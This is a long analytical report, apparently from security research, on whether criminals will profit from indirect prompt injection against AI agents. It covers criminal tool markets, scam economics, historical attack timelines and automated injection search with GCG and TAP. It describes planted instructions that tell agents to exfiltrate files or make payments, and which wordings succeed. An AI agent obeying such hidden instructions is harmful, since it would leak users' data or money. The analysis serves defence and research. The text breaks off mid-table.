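In July 2026, Proofpoint described tools on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for agents. A buyer still has to find an agent that will follow the instructions. One sample PDF looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs, reported nothing suspicious because the file contains no malicious code. Proofpoint doubts that the attack would work, because the instruction is in a part of the file that an agent may never process.

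The calendar tool looks more practical. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appears in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. An agent that summarises the meeting will also read the "agenda", where the attacker tells it to upload data and then delete the instruction. Criminals also plan to put instructions in online advertisements, for example in an image's text description, so that an agent could encounter them on an otherwise legitimate page.

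These advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that anyone has bought a tool, that an agent has obeyed one of its messages, or that a buyer has earned back the fee. Proofpoint has not seen criminals use hidden text in email regularly or on a large scale.

### A market for deceiving people

Two other 2026 studies of criminal markets describe no tools for planting instructions in content that agents read. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) covers AI services sold to criminals, and Sophos' *AI in the underground* covers forum discussions of AI. This is only weak evidence that injection tools are rare, because both studies had a broader subject than Proofpoint's, and Sophos chose its examples to show variety.

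Most of the criminal AI tools that security companies describe help criminals deceive people. According to Rapid7, buyers use FraudGPT, on sale since 2023, to design fake login pages and write phishing emails and scam scripts. Sophos found advertisements for voice bots that make fraudulent phone calls. These tools make defrauding people cheaper and the scams more convincing, so an attack on agents has to earn more before it becomes the better choice.

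Rapid7 and Sophos also give reasons to distrust sellers. The creator of WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, shut it down in August 2023. Rapid7 says the products now using its name share none of its code and are often thin layers over commercial models. It considers many smaller brands scams. One seller in Sophos's sample advertised a connection to Claude in an update to Cobalt Strike, an established intrusion tool. Sophos thinks such features mostly add convenience.

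Sophos adds that only a limited number of criminals use generative AI to deceive people. Forum members ask each other for help with basic setup, and some worry that AI will replace them as malware writers. People who need this much help are unlikely to write and test their own attacks on agents, although a ready-made tool would save them most of the effort.

### What a hijack has to earn

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, divides a criminal's work into choosing a target, gaining access and turning that access into money. An attack is profitable only if the average gain across all attempts, including failed ones, exceeds the cost of all three steps. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft Research report, illustrates this with passwords based on a dog's name. A criminal who knows the name may occasionally get into a bank account, but learning the names of a million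 users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

For messages aimed at agents, the calculation is:

expected profit = N × a × p × s × v − C

- N is the number of messages sent.
- a is the share read by an agent with useful permissions.
- p is the attack success rate against those agents.
- s is the share of hijacks that the criminal turns into money.
- v is the value of each hijack that pays.
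- C is the total cost.

The table uses invented numbers to compare an attack on agents with an ordinary scam. It assumes that the scam deceives 0.1% of recipients and that s and v are the same for both.

| | Attack on agents | Scam aimed at people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Read by an agent with useful permissions | 20,000 (2%) | Not needed |
| Successful attacks | 200 (1% of those read) | 1,000 (0.1% of those sent) |
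| Turned into money (20%) | 40 | 200 |
| Income at $500 each, before costs | $20,000 | $100,000 |

A criminal who could do only one would choose the scam over the attack on agents. The attack would match the scam if five times as many messages reached a useful agent, or if its success rate rose from 1% to 5%.

The result depends heavily on how easy people are to deceive. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) cites a spam campaign that infected about four computers per million emails. At that rate, the 200 hijacked agents would outnumber the human victims by about 50 to one. He also cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails worked 16% of the time and personalised ones 72%. The invented 0.1% lies between the spam and phishing rates.

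The invented incomes are probably too generous. Herley mentions a campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,800, or $8 per million.

### When does a new target become worth attacking?

O'Donnell (2008) used a similar comparison to predict when criminals would start writing malware for Macs. Criminals had mostly ignored Macs even though, according to Securelist, the 2007 "Month of Apple Bugs" had shown that the system was full of exploitable flaws.

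His model assumes that every Windows user runs antivirus software that stops 80% of new malware, that no Mac user runs any, and that all computers are worth the same amount, v. If f is the share of computers that run Windows, the two targets pay equally well when:

(1 − 0.8) × f × v = (1 − f) × v

The value v cancels out, leaving f = 5/6. Criminals should therefore switch once Macs make up more than one-sixth of all computers, or about 17%.

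Criminals switched to Macs earlier than O'Donnell had expected. According to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), the Flashback malware infected around 700,000 Macs in April 2012, when Macs had a market share of about 11%. O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus software improving more than he had expected, which made Windows less profitable to attack. In a Forbes article reproduced by MacSurfer, Andy Greenberg put a 93% detection rate, the worst result in a then-recent antivirus test, into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5%. The best result, 99.7%, would put the threshold at 0.3%.

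The model can explain why criminals switch, but it is too sensitive to predict when. A writer for SecurityBrief Asia similarly called the one-sixth figure arbitrary, while accepting the economic argument behind it. The Mac's market share was uncertain too. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) puts it at 9.7% of computer sales in late 2010, but at between 11.7% and 17.6% of web visitors in several countries a few months later.

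O'Donnell acknowledged that he had left out the cost of learning to attack a new system, which may have mattered a great deal. A specialist interviewed for Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* attributed the small number of Mac attacks to the lack of a market in Mac malware, which forced attackers to build their own tools. A market was beginning to form by May 2011, when Krebs on Security (2011) reported on a crime kit that its seller advertised as the first for Macs. O'Donnell told Computerwoche that people were "testing the waters". The injection tools Proofpoint found may be at a similar stage.

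His equation can be adapted to agents. Suppose a criminal has to choose between an attack that works only on people, with a 0.1% success rate, and one that works only on agents, with a 1% success rate. The two pay equally when agents are about 9% of the targets:

0.1% ÷ (0.1% + 1%) ≈ 9%

If models become more resistant, the threshold rises. At a success rate of 0.2%, which Anthropic reports for single attempts against Claude Opus 5, agents would have to make up a third of all targets. This calculation assumes that agents and people are equally valuable victims, which is as doubtful as O'Donnell's assumption about computers.

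### Why not attack both?

The criminals O'Donnell described had to choose between Windows and Macs because malware written for Windows wouldn't run on a Mac. But one email can carry both a scam for the person and hidden text for the agent, so a criminal can attack agents before they become the better target if the hidden text earns more than it costs to add.

In the invented example, one hijack in five earns $500, so the average hijack is worth $100. An attacker needs 1.5 hijacks to recover the cost of a $150 tool. At a 1% success rate, that means agents with useful permissions must read only 150 messages a month.

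Herley applies the same test to personalised spam. If personalising the emails in a typical campaign made them 4.5 times as effective, the sender could afford to spend only about $0.00002 more on each one. Human effort costs far more, so only fully automated personalisation would pay. Hidden text passes the test because sending the same text to another recipient costs almost nothing.

The hidden text could also lose the criminal some human victims by causing spam filters to block more of the emails. Losing a fifth of those victims would cost $20,000 in the example, which would cancel the entire gain from agents. An agent that notices the text could warn a user who would otherwise have fallen for the scam. Even if the attack on an agent succeeds, a fraudster who persuades people to transfer money may have no use for a folder of stolen spreadsheets.

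Criminals could also be attacking agents through hidden text in email already, without anyone noticing. That is unlikely on a large scale, since an email-security company like Proofpoint is well placed to spot hidden text in bulk email, though it could miss a few carefully targeted messages. Another possible explanation for the lack of widespread attempts is that few messages reach an agent useful to an attacker.

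### How many agents can a message reach?

The best recent survey of companies' use of agents is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, 22% said so, about the same as before.

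The share of organisations using agents greatly overstates how many have agents an attacker could use. A company counts as scaling agents even if only one department does so, and the shares for individual departments are much lower. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. An agent that plans a factory's production may never read a message from a stranger. Others may read such messages but need a person's approval to send anything out, or be unable to send anything at all.

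The survey didn't measure these limits, so any estimate of a relies on guesses. For an email sent to someone at work, the table multiplies the survey's figures by low, middle and high guesses for the other conditions. The 29% is the average for all respondents whose organisation's size is known.

| Condition | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer is scaling agents | 22% | 29% | 40% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
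| An agent reads this person's email | 5% | 20% | 50% | Guess |
| The agent opens this message | 20% | 50% | 80% | Guess |
| The agent can do something useful to a criminal without approval | 20% | 50% | 80% | Guess |
| All four (a) | 0.04% | 1.5% | 13% | Product |

The highest estimate is about 300 times the lowest, so the 2% in the invented example is plausible but far from established. The estimates could also be too low for some groups. Employees may use agents their company doesn't know about, and software developers have adopted them quickly, as the Nx theft showed.

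Even the lowest estimate wouldn't make hidden text unprofitable by itself. Out of a million emails, about 440 would reach a useful agent. At a 1% success rate, that gives four or five hijacks worth about $440 in total, which is more than the $150 fee. At a 0.2% success rate, the expected income would fall to about $90, less than the fee. So a small installed base could explain the criminals' restraint only together with another factor, such as better resistance or less valuable hijacks.

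An attacker also needs to know how similar the agents are. Flashback could spread quickly because its targets all had the same flaw in Apple's version of Java. Companies' agents use different models, tools and settings, and Van der Veken reports that more business leaders now want to build AI tools in-house. But many of these agents rely on the same few models, and in the Gray Swan contest, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others. The McKinsey survey has no data on which models or programs companies share, so we can't tell from it how many agents a single message could affect.

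### Finding the right agent

If bulk email reaches too few useful agents, a criminal could look for them one at a time, but this is usually a bad business, as Herley explains in a 2010 paper. The cost of a bulk attack rises much more slowly than the number of targets, while the cost of an attack that takes effort for each target rises in proportion. At an hour of minimum-wage work per target, the $2,800 that the spam campaign brought in would cover only 386 people. To do as well as the spammer, this criminal would need a far higher success rate or much richer victims.

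Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that targeting also gets harder as good targets become rarer. His 2016 paper gives a way to calculate how much harder. Suppose one target in 10,000 would pay off, and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. The criminal must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. In the invented example, only 40 of a million messages earn money, or one in 25,000, so the sign would have to be 1,250 times as common.

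Attackers can rarely tell from an email address whether its owner uses an AI agent, but a GitHub project's public workflow files often show whether the project uses one. This may be why attackers on GitHub tailored so many of their hidden instructions.

Criminals could learn from experience which companies are worth attacking, but Herley notes that they need many victims before they can see what the victims have in common. Hidden text makes this especially difficult because a sender who gets nothing back can't tell whether the recipient has no agent, the agent never opened the message, or the model refused.

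AI may weaken this part of Herley's argument. Rapid7 reports that criminals already use AI to profile targets and translate messages, which once took a person time for each victim. If software can also identify which companies run vulnerable agents, tailored attacks could take almost as little effort per victim as bulk ones.

### Turning access into money

Herley argues that gaining access is often the easy part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices, so the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limits how much thieves can steal. Control of a computer is worth even less on average. In the market Herley cites, criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in wealthy countries, or less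 than 20 cents each.

The people behind Flashback also struggled to make money from the machines they infected. MacRumors' *Security Firm Symantec Analyzes the Profitability of the OSX.Flashback Botnet* (2012) reports that they generated $14,000 in three weeks by hijacking clicks on advertisements. They had installed the necessary component on only about 10,000 of more than 600,000 infected Macs. They apparently never received the money, because advertising companies check their partners before paying.

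A criminal who hijacked an agent would often face similar problems. The instructions in Proofpoint's samples are mostly for stealing files, financial data or passwords, which the thief still has to sort and then sell or use. If only 2% of hijacks led to a payment, instead of the 20% in the example, the average hijack would be worth $10, and the criminal would need 15 of them to recover the price of the $150 tool. A page that requests payment from the agent itself, such as the one Zscaler found for a fake software licence, avoids the need to sell or use stolen data, but it works only on agents that can spend money.

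Nobody has measured s for attacks on agents, but the example probably overstates it more than any other factor. Criminals have often struggled to profit from large numbers of compromised computers and passwords, and there is little reason to expect hijacked agents to be easier to profit from. A larger supply of hijacked agents could also reduce v. Herley's 2010 paper argues that mass attacks turn stolen goods into cheap commodities, so the first criminals to hijack agents at scale might earn more per victim than those who follow.

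His estimates cover only criminals who want money, so they don't apply to spies or vandals. He considered ransomware one option among several and thought it worked best on people without good backups. Ransomware has since become a major criminal business, which shows how much a new way of collecting money can change the value of the same access.

AI could have a similar effect by making stolen data easier to use. Rapid7 says models can already summarise large collections of documents and pick out material for extortion or fraud. Sophos reports that in March 2026 a well-established forum member announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace that supposedly uses machine learning to sort stolen corporate data and sell it in parts. Sophos hasn't confirmed that it works as advertised. If it does, a thief who tricks an agent into sending thousands of spreadsheets would no longer have to read them to find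 the few worth selling.

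## How quickly could routine exploitation follow?

Past cases vary too much to predict when routine exploitation will begin. SQL injection took more than nine years to go from public description to mass use, and attackers still haven't made mass use of Spectre, a flaw in nearly every processor, after more than eight. They already exploit some ordinary flaws in agent software within a day of disclosure. How soon they routinely use instructions hidden in content probably depends less on finding attacks that work, which software can now do in hours, than on whether one attack works on many agents and earns money.

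### SQL injection, Mirai and Spectre

Jeff Forristal, a security researcher writing as Rain Forest Puppy, described SQL injection in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998. In 2004 a thief used it to steal card details from CardSystems, a payment processor. The free program sqlmap, which automatically finds and exploits SQL injection flaws, appeared in 2006, though cruder tools already existed. The first very large campaigns came in 2008, when attackers used search engines to find vulnerable sites and put malicious scripts on hundreds of thousands of pages.

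Attacks on connected devices have no clear starting date because nobody had to discover the weakness. Cameras and routers often came with factory passwords that their owners never changed. A worm called psyb0t was spreading among home routers by early 2009. In 2012 an anonymous researcher took over about 420,000 devices, mostly through default or missing passwords, to map the internet. The Mirai malware appeared in August 2016 and infected about 600,000 devices at its peak. Its author published the source code at the end of September, and other criminals soon ran their own versions.

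In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre, which a malicious program can use to read other programs' memory. The researchers published example code, and the security company Immunity added an exploit to its commercial testing kit, but no mass campaign is known.

| Attack | First public description | First packaged tool | First mass campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | December 1998 | 2006 for sqlmap; cruder tools earlier | 2008 |
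| Default passwords on connected devices | No agreed date | By 2009 (psyb0t) | 2009 or 2016, depending on the threshold |
| Spectre | January 2018 | 2018 | None known |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | On sale by July 2026 | None known |

The last row starts with a paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, who named indirect prompt injection. If indirect prompt injection followed SQL injection's schedule, the first mass campaign would come around 2032. The cases differ in ways that matter more than the dates, so this isn't a forecast.

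Mirai's targets were easy to find, used passwords from a short list, and had no provider that could fix them all at once. Attackers could also make money by renting out the infected devices to knock websites offline. Spectre was much less useful to attackers because it required running code on the victim's machine first, and someone who can do that usually has simpler ways to steal data. Makers of browsers and operating systems also shipped protections quickly.

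Attacks that use hidden text partly resemble both cases. Many agents run on the same few models, much as the devices Mirai infected shared passwords. But the developers of those models can change them centrally, and criminals can deceive people instead, which is easier.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember SQL injection and Mirai because attackers succeeded with them on a large scale. A list of famous attacks therefore leaves out most of the weaknesses that researchers described and criminals ignored. Adding Spectre, one of those ignored weaknesses, helps a little, but it is also famous, and one example can't show how common such cases are.

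Records of individual software flaws give a better idea. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that attackers have exploited only about 6% of published flaws. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* counts 13,807 exploited flaws by July 2024 and notes that the share has held steady.

Figures for recent flaws are lower. According to Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), attackers exploited 146 of the roughly 18,100 high- and critical-severity flaws published in 2025, or 0.8%, up from under 0.1% in 2022. The 0.8% figure is consistent with the 6% figure because attackers have had less time to exploit new flaws.

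The security company VulnCheck divides the number of flaws first known to be exploited in a period, whatever their age, by the number of flaws published in that period. This ratio was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). It fell because the number of newly exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number of newly published ones.

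Even a public demonstration doesn't make exploitation likely. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports on a study of flaws disclosed in 2023 by the security company Mandiant, which found no known exploitation for 72% of flaws with public exploit code and 58% of flaws that received media coverage.

Exploit code may now be an even weaker sign that a flaw will be exploited. VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* (2026) counts 10,480 flaws from 2025 with exploit code, and attributes much of the growth in such code to AI-generated demonstrations, some of which don't work. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, and about 422 of them (47.7%) had 2025 identifiers. So at most about 4% of the 2025 flaws with exploit code were on the list, though this share isn't directly comparable with Mandiant's figures.

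Attackers tend to choose flaws that are simple and reliable to exploit. Mandiant contrasts two flaws from 2023. Attackers quickly exploited a missing login check in a WordPress payment plugin once exploit code was public, because they could automate the attack. They took much longer to exploit a memory flaw in Fortinet's network software, despite immediate publicity, because they had to get past several protections. An injection that works on some agents and fails unpredictably on others is more like the Fortinet flaw, at least until someone makes it reliable.

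These percentages describe single flaws, so they don't measure the probability that prompt injection will become routine. Prompt injection is a class of attack, like SQL injection, and most individual SQL injection flaws could go unexploited while the class as a whole did enormous damage.

### How can the time to exploit be negative?

Security companies measure the time to exploit in different ways. Mandiant counts the days from the software maker's release of a patch to the first known exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which works with Mandiant, defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is public, so each zero-day adds a negative number to the average.

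Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, one of them 60 days before its patch, another two days before, and the others one, three and ten days after:

mean = (−60 − 2 + 1 + 3 + 10) ÷ 5 = −9.6 days

The median, or middle value, of the five is one day after the patch. Most of these flaws had a patch before anyone exploited them, and a single early attack made the mean negative. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets the −7 days as showing that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists. The mean alone can't show this, but Mandiant's study of 2023 flaws supports the claim, because attackers exploited 97 of its 138 flaws before a patch came out.

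Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. For high- and critical-severity flaws, it reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year, while the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. The mean is far above the median because a few flaws were added long after publication. CISA can also list a flaw well after the first attack.

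VulnCheck's figures show more of the spread. The table covers the 495 flaws with a first known exploitation in the first half of 2026.

| Time from publication to first known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| More than 2 years | 92 | 19% |

The median therefore falls between one month and one year, much later than Rapid7's five days, probably because VulnCheck includes flaws of any age and severity. VulnCheck also finds no rise in early attacks. About 200 flaws were known to have been exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 and 194 in the two previous years.

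All three measures cover only flaws that attackers eventually exploit, and most flaws are never exploited. The five-day figure means that defenders may have less than a week when attackers want a flaw. The true times may be even shorter because, according to an older Mandiant analysis published on Google Cloud, victims often don't disclose when exploitation began and some early attacks probably go unseen.

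These statistics apply directly to the software around agents, and the first attempts to exploit Langflow and Marimo, which came within a day of disclosure, are consistent with them. Prompt injection has no equivalent of the patch date. A patch removes a specific flaw from a specific version, whereas a new model usually makes injections less likely to succeed without stopping all of them. The provider may deploy the new model without notice, and customers may keep using the old one.

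Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak chain of flaws in May 2025, but there is no known exploitation to compare that date with. In the Cline case, someone published the tampered release eight days after the weakness became public. But Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, so the thief probably took the publishing token before then. The time to exploit is eight days if measured to the release, but probably close to zero, or negative, if measured to the theft of the token.

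A more useful measure for hidden text would be the time from a technique's first public demonstration against a named product to its first confirmed victim. Both dates would then refer to the same technique, although the measure would still miss attacks that nobody notices.

### Software that writes injections

The tools on sale for $150 a month place instructions in emails and calendar invitations, but somebody still has to find wording that gets an agent to follow them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested whether software can find that wording, using two methods that other researchers had developed to make chatbots produce forbidden content.

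GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs a copy of the model's weights. It surrounds the attacker's instruction with 30 tokens of apparent nonsense, then repeatedly replaces those tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The team ran 800 rounds of replacements, with 256 candidates in each.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) requires only the ability to send text to the agent and see its response. One language model, here GPT-5, writes several versions of an injection. The target agent processes each version, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, scores the agent's response from 1 to 10. The software discards the lowest-scoring versions and uses GPT-5 to improve the rest, for up to five rounds.

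Hofer and colleagues attacked agents built on two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B, and on GPT-5, a leading model at the time. They ran the agents in AgentDojo, a simulator of office, banking, travel and messaging work, on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They repeated each search four times and tried every resulting injection six times.

| Target | Method | One injection per task | One injection for many tasks |
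|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 | TAP | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | GCG, developed on the small models | under 1% | under 1% |

The team couldn't run TAP against Gemma for technical reasons. On Qwen, unoptimised instructions already worked about 25% of the time on messaging tasks and 20% on banking tasks, but hardly ever on office or travel tasks. TAP raised the rate on messaging tasks to about 67% when it wrote one injection per task, while office tasks remained the hardest to attack, so automation widened the existing differences between task types.

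Although the average for GPT-5 was 4.7%, the software found at least one successful injection for 30% of the combinations in four searches. An attacker who can test injections first and send only the best one may do much better than the average.

The successful injections also differed by model. Qwen often followed fake administrator orders, which GPT-5 mostly ignored. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary content, such as payment details on a bill, or presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required. A filter that looks for commanding language would probably miss them. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped many attacks even when the injection forbade questions.

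### Does one attack work everywhere?

The reusable injections worked across tasks more readily than across models. The team developed them on 18 task combinations, none of which involved travel. On Qwen, TAP's injections worked nearly as well on travel tasks as on familiar ones. On GPT-5, they worked on new combinations of office, banking and messaging tasks, but never on travel tasks. So an attacker may not need to know exactly what the user asked for, but does need to know roughly what the agent is used for.

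Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. Reusable injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested only GCG this way, so the study doesn't show whether TAP's more readable texts would transfer better.

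Attacks developed against one model may also work on others. In the Gray Swan contest, people wrote the attacks in ordinary language, and those that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others. Attacks that beat a weak model failed on strong ones in both studies. A criminal who wants a widely usable attack would therefore do best to develop it against the most resistant model available, which takes the most effort.

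A search with TAP took about 0.6 hours for one task and 2.4 hours for a reusable injection. GCG took 1.5 and 21.9 hours, respectively, on one Nvidia H200, a high-end processor for AI work. The study gives no cost in dollars, but at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, four TAP searches for a reusable injection would cost about $40, plus fees for the models that write and score the texts. Even if those fees were several times that, the total would be small for an attack that can go out in a million emails.

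These conditions favoured the attacker. The software had information about the agent's tools and instructions and received every response, none of which would be visible to someone attacking a company's private agent. It also faced no defences beyond the model's own training. AgentDojo is an uncertain guide to real systems, as the tests on code-reviewing agents showed. On the other hand, the scoring model was unreliable, and about half the successes it reported against Qwen were failures. A more accurate scoring model would make the search more efficient.

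### What automation would change for a criminal

Automation mainly changes who can attack and how quickly attackers can recover from a fix. Someone who can't write an injection could run a program that does, just as people who knew little about databases could attack them with sqlmap. When a provider blocks an attack's wording, an automated search for new wording takes hours, while rewriting the attack by hand could take days and might not work.

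It can also raise the attack success rate. In the invented campaign from the comparison with ordinary scams, agents with useful permissions read 20,000 of a million messages, and a fifth of the hijacks earn $500 each. The income depends on the success rate as follows:

- At 0.2%, 40 hijacks earn $4,000.
- At 1%, 200 hijacks earn $20,000.
- At 4.7%, 940 hijacks earn $94,000, nearly as much as the $100,000 from the scam aimed at people.

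The 4.7% comes from a simulator and an older model, so the last figure is a generous guess. If only 2% of hijacks paid, it would fall to $9,400. Automation doesn't help the criminal turn hijacks into money, and it can't put more agents within reach.

Better models help both attackers and defenders. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5, the success rate of reusable injections fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. Models sometimes refuse to write attacks. GPT-5-mini returned an empty injection in 37% of failed searches, but only 2% after the team described the work as a security assessment. In a few cases, the model wrote an injection that included a warning to the target not to trust it. A criminal could falsely claim to be doing a security assessment or use an open model that isn't trained to refuse.

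Defenders can run the same searches and train on the results. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, whose attacks succeeded far less often against GPT-6 Astra than against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have an advantage because they can test an unreleased model for as long as they like. But an attacker needs to find only one type of text that the developer's software never tried.

### What could speed or slow the change?

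The most dangerous development would be a popular agent that many people install with the same settings and allow to spend money or publish software. Criminals would have a large number of nearly identical targets, as they did with Mirai. One tested injection could work on most of them, and criminals could make the agent pay them directly instead of having to sell stolen data.

Agents' permissions already seem to be growing faster than control over them. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale cites a survey in which 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. The survey came from an industry group and a company that sells agent security. Agents can also exceed their permissions without an attacker being involved. Kale also cites a draft standard that reports finding no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers, the kind of server Postmark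 offers. Missing authentication would help people who attack the software directly more than those who rely on hidden text.

Criminals are also getting used to AI products as targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that known exploited flaws now include some in agents and workflow tools. AI also makes flaws cheaper to find. Kale notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of unknown flaws, and that one campaign of 1,000 runs against the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. So far attackers have exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to AI-assisted discovery, so something other than the difficulty of finding flaws was apparently holding most attackers back.

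Stronger models slow the shift to routine exploitation most directly, but only where people use them. A company that picks a small, cheap model to read every incoming message gives up much of the benefit, and Qwen's results show how large that loss can be. Central fixes also help, because a provider can protect every customer in a day. Fixes that block one particular text will be less useful against attackers who can generate new wording in hours, but those that close a route for data to leave, as Microsoft's did for EchoLeak, should last longer.

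Approval steps limit what an attacker gains from a successful injection, because the agent has to ask before it pays or sends anything. They become less effective as users tire of them or turn them off. Of the three brakes, this one depends most on ordinary users. It is also the one that commercial pressure works against, because people buy agents to avoid doing such steps themselves.

Routine exploitation will probably reach agents through packages and ordinary software flaws before it comes through hidden text. Criminals know how to profit from those attacks, and they don't have to persuade a model. If attacks through hidden text become routine, they will most likely start with coding agents and agents that can make payments, because strangers can reach them and a successful attack has an obvious use. This could happen quickly once one group shows that the attacks are profitable, as it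 did with copies of Mirai, but there is no good basis for predicting the year.

### Signs that the gap is closing

Signs of routine exploitation would probably appear in the criminal market before losses were confirmed. Renewed subscriptions to injection tools, customer complaints about results and rival sellers copying a product would all suggest real demand, though advertisements alone would not. A seller who gave a tool away for a share of the proceeds would be especially informative, since that only makes sense if hijacks earn money. Companies that watch closed forums, such as Proofpoint, are in the best position to see these signs. More demonstrations and more planted text would be weak evidence, since both can increase for years without victims.

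Repeated text with confirmed losses would be stronger evidence. If a page is written to make agents pay, investigators could look for many payments of exactly the requested amount, then ask some of the payers for logs showing whether an agent made the payment. The wallet that Zscaler examined had received payments, but not of the requested amount. Payment companies could run the same check on card transactions, which outsiders can't see.

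The clearest sign of routine exploitation would be the same attack appearing in the records of unrelated victims. Three unrelated companies tracing losses to one hidden instruction would be better evidence that the gap is closing than another 10,000 pages containing it. If their privacy terms allow the search, model providers could find such matches soonest because they process text for many customers. If reworded versions of the attack then appeared at other victims within days of each fix, attackers would almost certainly have automated the work and found it worth paying for.

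## How much should defenders spend before attacks become routine?

Defenders should pay early for protections that will cost more to add later, but they can often wait to buy protections aimed at one kind of attack. Two economic models show that waiting can be sensible even for a company that expects attacks. Both models assume that the company will notice an attack and recover from it, which is doubtful when the target is an agent. In a hypothetical one-year example, spending now is worthwhile if the yearly probability of an attack exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 1.8% to 15.4% depending on how likely the company is to need the protection next year anyway. Nobody has measured the real probability of an attack that uses hidden instructions.

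### Waiting as an option

Security budgets are limited, and defenders who spend early may protect against the wrong attack. For example, a filter for hidden instructions may do nothing against forged data. Newer models also tend to resist attacks better, so defenders get some protection without buying security products.

In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed waiting as an option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. They restated their example with Lei Zhou in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). A company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a non-refundable $1 million. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability. After one month the company will know which, and it can still hire them at the same price.

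| Decision | Result if savings are low | Result if savings are high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire now | −$520,000 | $1,400,000 | $440,000 |
| Wait a month, then hire only if savings are high | $0 | $1,200,000 | $600,000 |

Waiting costs the company $200,000 in the good case but saves it $520,000 in the bad one, so the company comes out $160,000 ahead on average. This advantage grows with the uncertainty and with the share of the money the company couldn't get back, and it would disappear if the consultants gave full refunds.

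The example assumes that the company learns the truth after a month without spending anything, and that a month without protection costs at most $200,000. The second assumption matters. If there were also a 10% chance of a $1.6 million breach in the first month that the consultants would have prevented, waiting would cost $160,000 more on average and lose its advantage.

Good information about attacks on other companies can also justify spending earlier. In the 2015 version, the company joins a group whose members report their breaches to each other, which lets it predict its own savings with 85% accuracy. If it hires at once after a high estimate and waits after a low one, its average gain rises to $646,000. However, Gordon (2007) told a US congressional subcommittee in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* that members of such groups tend to share little while hoping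 to learn a lot from the others.

### Letting attackers find the weakest point

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) also finds that waiting can pay, but in its model the company is unsure which attack to expect. The company faces 25 threats and can block each one at a known price. It has only a rough idea of how much each attack would cost the attacker, who knows exactly. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The company sees the attack and can block it before the next round.

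In the numerical example, the company protects an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% a round, and each successful attack costs $25,000. The table compares a company that can buy defences only once with one that can add more after each attack.

| Uncertainty about attackers' costs | One purchase: defences | One purchase: rounds with an attack | Later purchases allowed: defences at the start | Later purchases allowed: rounds with an attack |
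|---|---|---|---|---|
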